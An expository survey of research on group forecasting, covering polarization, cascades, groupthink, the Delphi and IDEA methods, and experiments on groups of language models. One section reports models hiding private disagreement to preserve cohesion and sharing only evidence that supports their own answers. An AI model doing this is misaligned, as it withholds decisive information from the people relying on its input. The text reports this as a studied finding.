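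*Open dissent* works against premature agreement. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues had 135 groups of three choose between four job candidates. Groups did badly when all their members began with the same wrong preference, and dissent improved decisions. The election experiment found no such benefit. Groups split between B and C chose A slightly less often than groups that mostly favoured B, but the difference was not statistically significant.

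Appointing someone to disagree is less reliable. *Improving deliberation* describes the evidence on devil's advocates as mixed and points out that listeners may discount objections the speaker doesn't believe. *Information sampling and group decision making*, by Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues, tested a procedure that required members to argue for assigned positions. Groups using it discussed more of their unshared information, but also more of what they all already knew.

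Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that teams shared more information when their discussions followed a set format, when members were told to cover all the information, or when members saw each other as cooperative. Teams also shared more when the task had an answer they could show to be correct. Forecasters lack that advantage, since nobody can demonstrate in May that the budget will pass in July.

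### Tests on groups of language models

Researchers can give a group of language models the same problem hundreds of times and change one condition at a time. Li and colleagues built a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks and tested 15 models from 2025, usually in groups of four copies of the same model. After discussion, the models were right 30.1% of the time on average, while a single model with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. The best group, four copies of Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67.1%.

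To find out where the groups went wrong, Li and colleagues changed how two of the models communicated on 18 of the tasks:

| Method | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Free discussion, with a summary after each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Structured exchange | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every fact disclosed in the first round | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The models' main problem was getting the evidence into the discussion, since they could use it once they had it. People seem to have trouble using the evidence as well, because Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's participants failed even when they had every fact.

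In the structured exchange, each model first had two turns to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason the leading option might be wrong. It then summed up the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. A panel of forecasters could follow these steps without knowing in advance which evidence was private. Simply telling GPT-4.1 to share everything it knew worked less well, raising its accuracy on three tasks from 23.3% to 46.7%.

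Longer discussion did not reliably help. On the same three tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10.8% after five rounds to 23.3% after 15, then fell to 13.3% after 20, although differences of this size on so few tasks could be chance. Making one of the four models argue against the rest raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. The choice of tasks also matters, since Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 88.9% in free discussion on these three but only 17.3% on the set of 18.

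Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. In their mathematical model, a member who privately disagrees with the majority hides this with probability c. A member who hides it then comes to believe the majority's answer with probability a. Members who speak up may reconsider when they see others disagree, and γ measures how much more often this leads them to the right answer than to the wrong one. A small minority with the right answer grows only if

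(1−c)γ > ca, or equivalently c < γ/(γ+a)

If a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, a group whose members hide their disagreement more than 55% of the time will lose its correct minority, however long it talks.

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these quantities for nine language models. On the team's own hidden-profile task and two of three other sets of tasks, groups gained less from discussion the further they were above their limit. The models hid disagreement less often when told to answer honestly and more often when told to value cohesion. Forcing models to always state their private answers in public helped only one of the four tested this way, because the other three already did so.

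Models that reason at length before answering hid their disagreement less often, but tended to share only the evidence that supported their own answer. The older and weaker GPT-4o-mini shared more of the decisive evidence and gained more from the discussion. The mathematical model also underestimated how often groups recovered from a wrong majority. It tracks only whether members' answers are right or wrong, and the extra recoveries happened when someone disclosed a decisive clue.

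## Group polarization and groupthink: when discussion misleads

Groups fail at hidden profiles because their members don't discuss the decisive evidence. Even when everybody speaks freely, a group can go wrong if its members mistake agreement for new evidence.

*Group polarization* occurs when discussion moves a group's average view further in the direction it already leaned. If five people put the chance of a ceasefire at 70% on average before they talk and 85% afterwards, the group has polarized, even though nobody in it disagrees. In politics, "polarization" usually means that two camps move away from each other. Group polarization can cause this, because two camps that each talk only among themselves may each become more extreme.

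Whether a panel's forecast has become more extreme depends on the reference point. A panel that raises its forecast from 5% to 8% has moved closer to 50%, but if such events happen 1% of the time, it has also moved further from the base rate.

### From the risky shift to a general pattern

*A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk* (Stoner, 1961), a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that groups were less cautious than their members. Before the 1960s, most people expected the opposite. Stoner gave male graduate students of industrial management twelve dilemmas. In one, a person with a secure job for life could join a new company with an uncertain future, and the students gave the lowest chance of the company being financially sound that would justify the move. They answered alone, then agreed on a unanimous group answer, then answered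 alone again.

Sunstein (1999), in *The Law of Group Polarization*, reports that 12 of 13 groups accepted more risk than their median member had before the discussion. Among private opinions, 39% moved towards risk, 16% moved towards caution and 45% did not change.

Psychologists named this the "risky shift", but the name was too narrow, because groups became more cautious on some questions, such as whether to marry or whether to board a plane with severe abdominal pain. Taiwanese groups became more cautious on many of the questions on which American groups became bolder. Chicago Booth's *Polarization* attributes the difference to where the groups started, since the median opinion before discussion best predicts the direction of the shift. *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* (Brauer, Judd and Gliner, 1995) reported that more than 200 studies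 had found such shifts in groups whose members all leaned the same way.

Discussion can also shift a group's judgment because one side is easier to argue, which Sunstein calls *rhetorical asymmetry*. He describes a study of mock juries that set punitive damages. When jurors rated how severely to punish a company, discussion made lenient juries more lenient and harsh juries harsher. But when they named a sum of money, discussion generally raised it, even for juries that had started low. In a follow-up, most law students agreed that it is easier to argue for a higher award than for a lower one.

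### The Colorado study

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, recruited 63 citizens from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. They discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in groups with others from their own city. The Boulder groups became more liberal on all three issues and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, so the cities ended further apart. Opinions within each group also became more alike.

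The study was small, and people in the same discussion aren't independent observations. Policy opinions also can't be scored like forecasts, so the results show which way people moved but not whether that brought them closer to the truth.

Discussion can also pull people away from their initial lean. The political scientist James Fishkin runs "deliberative polls", which bring together a varied group of citizens and give them balanced briefing material. Colorado Politics (2026) reports that in one of these polls, Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return home fell from 79% to 40% after participants learned that these immigrants pay significant taxes and have low crime rates. Sunstein notes that Fishkin's groups do not systematically polarize. He attributes this to the setting, since participants in the usual experiments supply all the arguments themselves.

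### Why groups move outwards

One explanation is that the group's pool of *persuasive arguments* is one-sided. Suppose each of five people knows three arguments that a ceasefire will come and one that it won't. If all their arguments are different, each person knows fifteen for and five against after the discussion, so the lead has grown from two arguments to ten.

Another explanation is *social comparison*. People like to see themselves, and to be seen, as a little bolder or more principled than average. When they learn that the others are as bold as they are, they take a more extreme position to stay above average.

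In experiments, people shifted their views after hearing new arguments without learning anyone's position, which social comparison can't easily explain. They also shifted after seeing only the others' positions, though about half as far as after a discussion. This second result doesn't prove that they cared about their image, because a position is also a clue to what its holder knows.

Evenly split groups offer a sharper test of why discussion shifts opinions. The two halves should move apart if people are competing to be good representatives of their side, but together if they respond to arguments, because each half hears something new. In *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*, Vinokur and Burnstein ran two experiments with 455 undergraduates and found that the halves moved together, by much more than like-minded groups usually move towards the extremes. The movement was largest for obscure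 facts, such as the population of the United States in 1900, and smallest for familiar disputes, such as capital punishment, where people had already heard the arguments.

This favours the persuasive-arguments explanation, but Sanders and Baron argued in 1977 that arguments mainly help people make shifts they already want to make for social reasons. Vinokur and Burnstein responded in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* that arguments alone are an adequate explanation. Sunstein thinks both mechanisms have massive support.

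Agreement can also make people's views more extreme by raising their confidence, even without any argument. People who are unsure tend to stay near the middle, and they move toward an extreme once somebody confirms their view. In *Social Corroboration and Opinion Extremity* (1996), dental patients rated the chair's comfort more extremely after another patient or the dentist had agreed with them.

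People can become more extreme by repeating their own opinion. Brauer and colleagues separated the effects of speaking and listening in a study of 140 students in 35 groups of four. The students met in pairs, and each spoke for 30 seconds on a political issue set by a schedule. Some stated their view on an issue six times and others never, almost independently of how often they heard about it. Those who repeated a view more often became more extreme. In a second experiment, the effect was stronger when students were told to use one another's arguments than when they were told not to.

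### When the shift is a mistake

Suppose five people each put the probability of a ceasefire at 70%. If all five rely on the same newspaper report, discussion should leave them at 70%. If each started at 50% and has a different, independent piece of evidence, each piece has a likelihood ratio of 7/3. The joint odds are (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, so discussion should move them all to 98.6%.

| Different pieces of evidence among the five | Right joint answer |
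|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 84.5% |
| 3 | 92.7% |
| 4 | 96.7% |
| 5 | 98.6% |

A group that goes from 70% to 95% may therefore have moved too far, or not far enough. Even the right direction depends on where the forecasters started. If all five began at 90% and each then saw independent evidence that lowered their forecast to 70%, the right joint forecast is about 1%. Sobel (2006), in *Information Aggregation and Group Decisions*, proves more generally that without some restriction on what people might have seen, their individual recommendations place no limit on what the group should decide once it pools its information.

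Under more ordinary assumptions, ideal reasoners often do polarize. In *Extremism and Social Learning*, Glaeser and Sunstein (2007) imagine people estimating how far some quantity lies from its usual value of 0. Three people get independent but noisy readings of 0, 1 and 2. Because one reading is weak evidence, each person moves only a fifth of the way from 0 towards it, which gives estimates of 0, 0.2 and 0.4. Three readings justify moving three-sevenths of the way towards their average of 1, so after sharing them everyone should estimate 0.43, which is further from 0 than any of the original estimates.

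The error comes when people treat repeated evidence as new. Glaeser and Sunstein call such people *Credulous Bayesians*. They update correctly except that they underestimate how much other people's opinions come from common sources, from an unrepresentative circle, or from a wish to please or mislead. Suppose half the variance of the error in each reading is common to everyone, and people ignore this completely. Their model then gives these mean squared errors:

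| People in the group | Ideal reasoners | Credulous Bayesians | What Credulous Bayesians think their error is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.01 |

Someone with no reading, who always answers 0, has an error of 0.25. So ten credulous people who talk to each other do worse than someone who knows nothing about the case, and they are more confident than any of them would have been alone. The same happens if discussion raises the five newspaper readers' forecast to 98.6%. If 70% was right, their expected Brier score rises from 0.42 to 0.58, which is worse than the 0.5 they would have scored by answering 50%.

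Glaeser and Sunstein think this describes Colorado better than ideal reasoning does, because the residents of each city had lived with the same influences for years and few could add anything new about climate science. This is plausible, but it is a judgment about what the participants already knew. *Rational Polarization* uses a simulation to show that reasoners who update correctly can also polarize if they share only their best evidence, and only with a few contacts. The evidence is then new to the listeners but incomplete.

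On questions with known answers, discussion can strengthen both good and bad tendencies. Glaeser and Sunstein cite a 1996 study of the *conjunction error*, the mistake of thinking that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. Groups made this error more often than individuals when most individuals made it, and less often when few did. Majority rule has a similar effect. If each of five people is independently right 70% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time, but if each is right 30% of the time, the majority is right only 16% of the time.

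### Information cascades

In an *information cascade*, people who speak in turn follow those before them and stop revealing their own information. Suppose five forecasters start with a 50% probability of a ceasefire, and each has an independent source that is right two-thirds of the time. They speak in order and say only "likely" or "unlikely". Anyone at exactly 50% goes with their own source.

| Speaker | Own source | What the speaker says | Forecast if everyone stated probabilities |
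|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Ceasefire | Likely | 67% |
| Tomas | Ceasefire | Likely | 80% |
| Marta | No ceasefire | Likely | 67% |
| Fourth | No ceasefire | Likely | 50% |
| Fifth | No ceasefire | Likely | 33% |

Marta's source points against a ceasefire, but she has heard two people whose sources point towards one, so "likely" is her best answer. She would have said it whatever her source showed, so the fourth speaker learns nothing from her and should also say "likely" regardless of his or her own source. A hundred more people could agree without adding any evidence. With sources this good, the group settles on the wrong answer 20% of the time, while a majority of 101 people who reported what their own sources showed would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

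The problem in this example is that one word carries too little information. Nobody has reasoned badly or cared what the others thought. The problem disappears if the speakers give exact probabilities, as the last column shows, or if everybody writes down an answer before hearing anyone else's.

Sunstein notes that experimenters can easily produce cascades in the laboratory. He distinguishes cascades, in which people adopt an existing view, from group polarization, in which they move to a more extreme one.

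### Reputational pressure

People also go along with a group because they fear what others will think of them. They then say something they don't privately believe, whereas Marta believed what she said. Both kinds of conformity probably occurred in Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, in which people picked which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People erred less than 1% of the time when alone, but 36.8% of the time when everyone else in the room, all working for Asch, gave the same wrong answer. Some said afterwards that they had thought they must be mistaken, but errors fell greatly when people could answer in private, which suggests that many had not wanted to stand out. When one other person gave the right answer, errors fell by three-quarters.

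When some people hide their doubts, others may take their silence for agreement. If Tomas privately doubts a forecast but supports it to keep Ines's good opinion, Marta will think two people believe it when only Ines does. An organiser can check for this by asking for private forecasts before and after the discussion. In Stoner's study the private answers had moved too, so his students were not just going along with the group in public.

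### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis studied how capable advisers could make terrible decisions together. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), he used the word *groupthink* for cases where people want unanimity so much that they stop assessing the alternatives realistically. Psychology Notes HQ's *Group Polarization vs Groupthink* explains that groupthink suppresses dissent, while group polarization strengthens opinions the members share.

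Janis's main examples were American foreign-policy failures, including the unpreparedness at Pearl Harbor, the Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He contrasted them with the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis, where he thought the advisers had deliberated well.

His central condition for groupthink was a cohesive group. The danger grew if its members had similar backgrounds and little contact with outsiders, if the leader pushed a favourite option, if the group had no methodical way of comparing options, and if it was under stress with little hope of finding a better plan. He listed eight symptoms. Members think the group is invulnerable and morally right. They explain away warnings and stereotype their opponents. They censor themselves, mistake silence for unanimity and put pressure on dissenters, and some become "mindguards" who shield the group from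 unwelcome information.

Later research gave the full model little support. Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller argued in a 1993 review that most of the evidence came from case studies of known fiascos, and that experiments had tested only parts of the theory, with mixed results. Choosing cases because they ended badly is a serious weakness, since groups that made good decisions may have had the same symptoms. In a 1977 laboratory test, Matie Flowers found that groups with a directive leader proposed fewer solutions and used fewer facts, but that cohesion made no difference. In 1992, Philip Tetlock and colleagues coded historians' accounts of Janis's cases and found that faulty structure and procedure were associated with the symptoms, but cohesion and stress were not.

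The best-supported parts of groupthink theory are the ones least specific to it. A leader who announces a preference early narrows the discussion, and people keep doubts to themselves, as Asch's experiments also suggest. The idea that closeness itself causes bad decisions has less support. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch even found that teams shared more information when members saw each other as cooperative.

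### Which dangers apply to forecasters?

A panel of forecasters usually has no leader with a plan to defend and doesn't need a unanimous decision, so most of Janis's conditions are absent. If its members record exact probabilities before they talk, cascades are also less likely. Scoring gives them a reason to say what they believe even if it is unpopular, though this incentive is weak if they won't be scored until 2100.

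Scoring does less to stop people from counting the same evidence twice. Overcoming Bias' *Echo Chamber Confidence* describes an experiment in which people estimated the calories in foods, saw three advisers' opinions and could then revise their answers. They received a bonus for accuracy, but according to the post, they still failed to recognise how much less they learn from like-minded advisers than from diverse ones.

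Anonymity does not fully prevent polarization either. Sunstein describes an experiment in which students discussed political questions either face to face or by computer from separate rooms, with instructions that either did or did not stress their membership of a group. Polarization was weakest among students in separate rooms who thought of themselves as individuals, and strongest among those in separate rooms who thought of themselves as group members. An organiser who hides people's names but labels them by camp may therefore make polarization worse.

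In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), superforecasters and experts held discussions in separate teams before they met in mixed ones. That order helps each side gather its own evidence, but it can also polarize the two sides, because forecasters hear mostly one side's arguments, their colleagues agree with them, and they have many chances to repeat their views. If it did, the two sides' median forecasts should have moved apart before the mixed teams met, and forecasts within each side should have become more alike. One would have to read the written reasons and see how many were new to tell whether such a shift was a mistake.

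## The Delphi method: anonymous rounds with feedback

Meetings let forecasters share evidence, but they also favour whoever talks most. The Delphi method is designed to let forecasters share evidence without meeting. Panellists answer a question by anonymous questionnaire, see a summary of the panel's answers, and then answer again.

The method comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. *The Delphi Method* (1969), a RAND report by Norman Dalkey, traces it to 1953, when he and Olaf Helmer added repeated rounds with feedback to RAND's earlier work on combining opinions statistically. Dalkey thought the name misleading because the procedure has little in common with an oracle. The method spread quickly in the late 1960s, mainly because companies used it to forecast technology.

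Rowe and Wright, in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, list four features that define a Delphi procedure. Each addresses a weakness of ordinary meetings.

| Feature | What happens | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Nobody knows who gave which answer | Deference to dominant people, high status or a majority |
| Iteration | Panellists answer the same question again | Defending an earlier answer to save face |
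| Controlled feedback | A facilitator passes on only a summary | Irrelevant talk, and too much attention to the most vocal |
| Statistical summary | The mean or median of the final answers is the group's answer | Pressure to agree, and the loss of minority views |

Panellists also give their first answers before seeing anyone else's, so an information cascade cannot start in that round.

In the classical version, panellists begin by saying which issues matter, and the facilitator turns their answers into a questionnaire. Laboratory studies usually skip this step, and many give panellists only an average as feedback.

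### One question over three rounds

Suppose it is early August, and a city wants to know whether its new metro line will open by 31 December. It asks Ines, Tomas, Marta and two other experts, Felix and Ruth.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Tomas | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Marta | 65% | 65% | 45% |
| Felix | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| Ruth | 90% | 75% | 50% |
| Median | 65% | 65% | 45% |
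| Middle half of the panel | 60–70% | 60–70% | 40–50% |

After round 1, the facilitator tells everyone the median and the range of the middle half of the forecasts. Ruth sees that her forecast is far above the others and lowers it to 75%. This doesn't change the median, because her forecast is still above it.

Ines and Ruth are still outside the middle range, so the facilitator asks them for their reasons. Ruth writes that the mayor has promised to open the line this year. Ines writes that the operator hasn't yet submitted its safety file, which the regulator usually takes four months to review. The facilitator sends both reasons to the whole panel without names.

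In round 3, everyone except Ines lowers their forecast, and the median falls to 45%. The city now has a forecast that reflects the safety file. The experts still disagree by up to 30 points, and nobody has asked them to agree on one figure.

### Who holds firm and who moves

Dalkey explains why this should work by dividing the panel into *holdouts*, who keep their first answer, and *swingers*, who change it. If the holdouts are more accurate to begin with and the swingers move towards the group's average, the average will move towards the truth.

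Suppose the right answer to a question is 100. Half the panel are holdouts with an average answer of 90, and the other half are swingers with an average of 50, so the panel's average is 70. If the swingers move halfway to the panel's average, their average rises to 60 and the panel's rises to 75. But if the right answer is 50, the same change takes the panel's average further from it. The explanation therefore depends on better-informed people changing their answers less.

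In Dalkey's experiments, the holdouts did tend to be more accurate than the swingers in the first round. But they also tended to be near the median, and people further from it were more likely to change their answer. Most of his holdouts were therefore unlike Ines, who kept an unpopular forecast because she knew something the others didn't. Dalkey described two forces on each person, a "pull of the median" and a weaker pull of the true answer. The pull of the true answer must have had some effect, because the whole panel improved relative to the holdouts between rounds, and movement towards the average cannot explain that.

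Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, tested what makes people change their answers. They gave 252 people ten yes-or-no forecasting questions, then showed them 6 to 18 answers, with reasons, that other people had written earlier. Two-thirds of these answers were always the opposite of the participant's own. Participants could then revise their forecast.

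At most, just over one answer in ten changed. Changes for the better and for the worse roughly balanced, so accuracy did not improve overall. People who were less confident at the start were no more likely to change their answers, although an earlier study of Australian football forecasts had suggested they would be. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking changed their answers more often.

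This weakens Dalkey's explanation less than it seems to, because most first answers were right, so equal numbers of changes in both directions mean that people with wrong answers changed more often. If 65 of 100 answers are right at first and five change each way, 8% of the right answers change and 14% of the wrong ones do. The experiment also showed people who had the right answer a majority that favored the wrong one, which would happen less often in a real panel where most people start out right. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that people who know more will be more confident, or that reading a good argument is enough to change people's minds.

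### Delphi against averages and meetings

In 1968, Dalkey and his colleagues asked students, mainly from the University of California, Los Angeles, for figures they didn't know but could make an informed guess at, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. Between the first and second rounds, the panel's median became more accurate on 89 questions, became less accurate on 51, and stayed the same on 80. The typical improvement was small.

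Some of this gain could come from thinking about a question twice. To test this, Dalkey asked some groups to answer again without feedback, using 20 questions each time.

| Second round | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Without feedback, a day later | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| Without feedback, half an hour later | 4 | 9 | 7 |

Reconsidering estimates without feedback did not help here, but the differences were small. Rowe and Wright cite two later studies in which groups without feedback did as well as or better than groups with it. Most experiments of this kind gave panellists only averages as feedback, which may be why it added so little.

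Dalkey also compared Delphi with discussion. Two groups of five took turns using each method, and Delphi was more accurate on 13 questions and discussion on 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. He reports a study by Robert Campbell in which graduate students forecast 16 economic indices. Delphi groups were more accurate on 13, and groups that could use any method they liked were more accurate on 2. When the Delphi groups then met to discuss a few of the indices, most of their forecasts got worse.

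Rowe and Wright counted the results of the studies published up to the late 1990s. Delphi outperformed simple averages, including the panels' own first-round averages, in 12 studies, did worse in 2 and did equally well in 2. Only five of the 12 found clear, statistically significant gains, and two of those five may have used the same data. The other seven gave weaker or conditional support. In one of those seven, panels of experts improved over the rounds but panels of non-experts did not.

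Rowe and Wright report that Delphi outperformed ordinary meetings in five studies and did worse in one. Their abstract mentions one tie, but their main text names two, along with a ninth study in which the better method depended on the task. In that study, Delphi did better on almanac questions but worse on forecasts, though the forecasts may simply have been harder.

These counts support Delphi, but they give a small study the same weight as a large one and don't show how big the gains were. Rowe and Wright also warn that researchers have used such different versions of Delphi that a harsh critic could say they weren't testing the same technique. Many of the panellists were students with little knowledge to share.

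### A larger comparison without private evidence

In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, Graefe and Armstrong (2010) assigned 227 students to 44 groups, 11 for each method. In a nominal group, people answer alone, talk, and then answer alone again. In a prediction market, they trade contracts whose final value depends on the right answer, so the price serves as the group's estimate. Every group answered ten factual questions, such as what percentage of Americans were 65 or older in 2000, given that the figure in 1900 was 4.1%.

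| Method | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 |
| Nominal groups | 5.92 |
| Prediction markets | 7.07 |
| Face-to-face meetings | 7.21 |

The differences between the four methods were not statistically significant overall. Delphi significantly beat meetings on two of the ten questions and did significantly worse on none. It was the only method that significantly improved on the average of its members' first estimates.

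Graefe and Armstrong chose questions on which nobody was likely to have special knowledge, so the experiment tests how well each method reduces noise, which simple averaging already does well. They expected structured methods to have a larger advantage when participants could tell each other something new. They also expected meetings to do worse in real organisations, where people have bosses, than in their student groups, which had no hierarchy.

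The students rated nominal groups and meetings as more cooperative and satisfying than Delphi, but they were most confident in the answers Delphi produced. An organisation that needs its experts to accept the result may reasonably care about these reactions, although people can enjoy a discussion that produces inaccurate answers.

### Feeding back numbers or reasons

In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright compared three kinds of second round. Some panellists saw only averages, some saw only the others' reasons, and some saw no feedback. Accuracy improved most among those who saw reasons. They changed their forecasts less than the others, but their changes tended to be towards the right answer. The other panellists made larger changes, which did not tend to improve their accuracy.

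In 1969, Dalkey found no benefit from sharing panellists' reasons with the panel. But his panellists were guessing almanac figures, and he asked for reasons only from people whose answers fell outside the middle half of the panel. He acknowledged that he had fed back only more opinions, and that hard information might have a different effect. Ines's report about the safety file is the kind of information he had in mind.

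Asking only outliers for reasons can also miss the most important evidence. In the budget example, Ines, Tomas and Marta each had a different private reason for optimism, but all three forecast 42.9%. A facilitator who follows the classical rule would find no outliers and might stop after one round, even though their combined evidence supports 87.1%. Rowe and Wright tentatively recommend collecting anonymous reasons from everyone, because people with similar forecasts may have reached them in different ways.

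### IDEA: discussion without consensus

Written summaries make it hard to clear up a misunderstanding. If Felix thinks "open" includes a ceremonial first ride and Ruth thinks it means a regular service, they may go through three rounds without noticing the difference. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) deals with this by letting panellists talk with a facilitator's help between their first and second estimates.

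In IDEA, forecasters estimate the probability of an event by giving the lowest plausible number, then the highest, then their best estimate. This order should stop them from fixing on one figure and drawing a narrow range around it. IDEA is less anonymous than Delphi because forecasters may learn who gave which first answer, but they can change their minds in the second round without anyone knowing.

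In the IARPA tournament, Hanea and colleagues tested IDEA on 155 questions with 150 participants, usually in groups of about ten. They could not rule out that accuracy improved only because participants took a second look at the questions. Dalkey's experiments suggest that a second look alone would not have been enough, but his students could not look anything up between rounds, while forecasters who return to a question can read new reports.

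Discussion could also make errors more correlated, which would reduce the effective number of forecasters, but Hanea and colleagues found essentially the same dependence between forecasts before and after discussion. They suspect that participants became more confident because they had seen each other's ranges, since those who took a more active part in the discussion did not give noticeably narrower ranges.

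### Does Delphi produce knowledge or conformity?

Critics of Delphi argue that repeated rounds may reduce disagreement without adding information. If the metro panel saw only the median of 65% and everyone moved halfway towards it, Ines would go up to 47.5% and Ruth down to 77.5%. The gap between them would shrink from 60 points to 30, and the median would still be 65%. The panel would look much more certain, although nobody had learned anything about the metro, and Ines would have moved towards the median despite having a well-founded objection.

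Dalkey concluded from his data that the panels' answers had converged too much for the accuracy they had gained. In the first round, panels whose answers were closer together tended to be more accurate. In the second round, the same spread of answers corresponded to a larger error than in the first. The final spread therefore understates the uncertainty, so anyone who uses a Delphi forecast should also look at the first-round spread.

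Defenders can reply that Delphi does not require agreement. Rowe and Wright advise organisers to stop when answers become stable, even if they are still far apart, and warn against adding rounds to force a consensus when panellists have good reasons to disagree. They think three rounds are usually enough. In one study accuracy rose until the fourth round, and in another it fell after the third. Panellists tend to drop out as the rounds continue, so a panel can appear to converge because its dissenters have left.

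Organisers can also change the feedback so that it draws people less towards the median. Dalkey suggested telling people only where they stood in the panel, for example that 80% of the others gave lower answers, so that they would have no target to move towards. Giving reasons without averages has a similar advantage, and Rowe and Wright's experiment gives some evidence that it works. However, Bolger and colleagues found that their participants mostly kept their answers despite a two-to-one majority against them. Anonymous feedback can therefore move people too much or too little, and organisers can't tell which has happened from the numbers alone.

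### Delphi panels on risks from AI

Researchers have recently used these methods to estimate risks from artificial intelligence, for which there are few past cases. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes an IDEA study of one step in a cyberattack. Cybersecurity experts saw the hardest task on a standard test that a hypothetical language model could solve. They then estimated the probability that a criminal group with access to the model would successfully develop and deploy malware. A concrete task gives experts something specific to discuss, but they still have to judge how well success on a test carries over to a real crime.

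A full risk model requires many such estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a procedure in which experts estimate every quantity in the model, discuss the medians and their reasons, and then estimate again. For the ransomware model in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), each expert had to give 50 best guesses in each of the two rounds, with a range and a written reason for every guess. The process takes weeks or months, so the researchers did not ask about steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success.

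*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, far more than the 5 to 20 that Rowe and Wright recommend. A panel of that size can cover more specialisms, but panellists can't closely read 271 other people's reasons, so a lot depends on how the organisers summarise them. Many of the study's authors were also panellists.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) replaces human experts with language models because human experts are scarce and expensive. Each model plays a different kind of expert and gives an estimate with reasons, and another model summarises the answers for the next round. Extra rounds therefore cost little. The exchange may correct mistakes or bring up different interpretations, but every simulated expert receives the same evidence, so it can't uncover a fact like the missing safety file unless that fact was in a model's training data.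 If all the experts are copies of one model, their errors are also likely to be correlated.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes doubts about whether expert elicitation suits a subject as new and technical as AI risk. Few people understand both AI development and the areas in which it might do harm, and it is unclear whether superforecasters can usefully estimate how much a model would help with a particular step of an attack. Dalkey could check whether his panels had moved in the right direction by looking up the number of telephones in Africa, but nobody can yet check most estimates of AI risk this way. A panel that revises its estimates between rounds should therefore publish its first estimates and its reasons along with the final number.

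## Discussion against averaging on questions with known answers

The Delphi experiments mostly kept people apart. Other researchers have let people see each other's answers or talk freely, and have checked the results against the correct answers. Any such exchange should be compared with the average of the answers people gave before it began. It is not enough for the typical member to improve, because averaging might have produced the same improvement without a meeting.

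An identity links the two comparisons:

average squared error of the members = squared error of their average + diversity

Diversity is the variance of the members' answers. Suppose Ines and Tomas estimate a quantity whose true value is 100, and after each round both move their estimates halfway towards the average of the two.

| Round | Answers | Members' average squared error | Squared error of the average | Diversity |
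|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 and 120 | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| 2 | 75 and 105 | 325 | 100 | 225 |
| 3 | 82.5 and 97.5 | 156 | 100 | 56 |

Both end closer to the truth than they began, but their average stays at 90. By the third round, the true value also lies outside the range of their answers, so someone who took the range as a guide would rule out the correct answer.

### Seeing other people's numbers

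Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested 144 students in Zurich for *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. The students sat in separate cubicles, in groups of 12, and answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime. They answered each question five times and earned money for every answer close to the truth. Between rounds they saw the group's average on two of the questions, everyone's individual answers on another two, and nothing on the other two.

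In the experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, students' answers became much less diverse when they could see other answers, but the error of the group's average changed only slightly. When they saw no other answers, neither changed much. The researchers also counted the answers above and below the truth and took the smaller number, so a group of 12 could score at most six. Seeing other answers lowered this score by about one, yet the students became more confident.

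The kind of average matters for questions like these, because a few people guess far too high. Switzerland registered 198 murders in 2006. The arithmetic mean of the students' first guesses was 838, while the geometric mean was 174. Lorenz and colleagues therefore measured error on a logarithmic scale. They suspect the small improvement they found was partly an accident. The students saw the arithmetic mean, which was usually much too high, and it pulled up answers that were mostly too low.

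Becker, Brackbill and Centola's *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) found that a group's average can improve when people see each other's answers, depending on who sees whose. They assigned people to online groups of 40 to estimate things such as the calories in a meal or the share of a crowd wearing hats. In 13 groups, each person saw the average answer of four others. In another 13, one person was at the centre of the network, and everyone else saw only that person's answer. Eight control groups revised their answers without seeing anyone else's. The table gives the error of the group's average, in standard deviations of people's first answers.

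| What people saw | First answers | Third answers |
|---|---|---|
| The average of four others | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| A central person whose answer lay in the direction of the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| A central person whose answer lay in the wrong direction | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Nothing | 0.69 | 0.68 |

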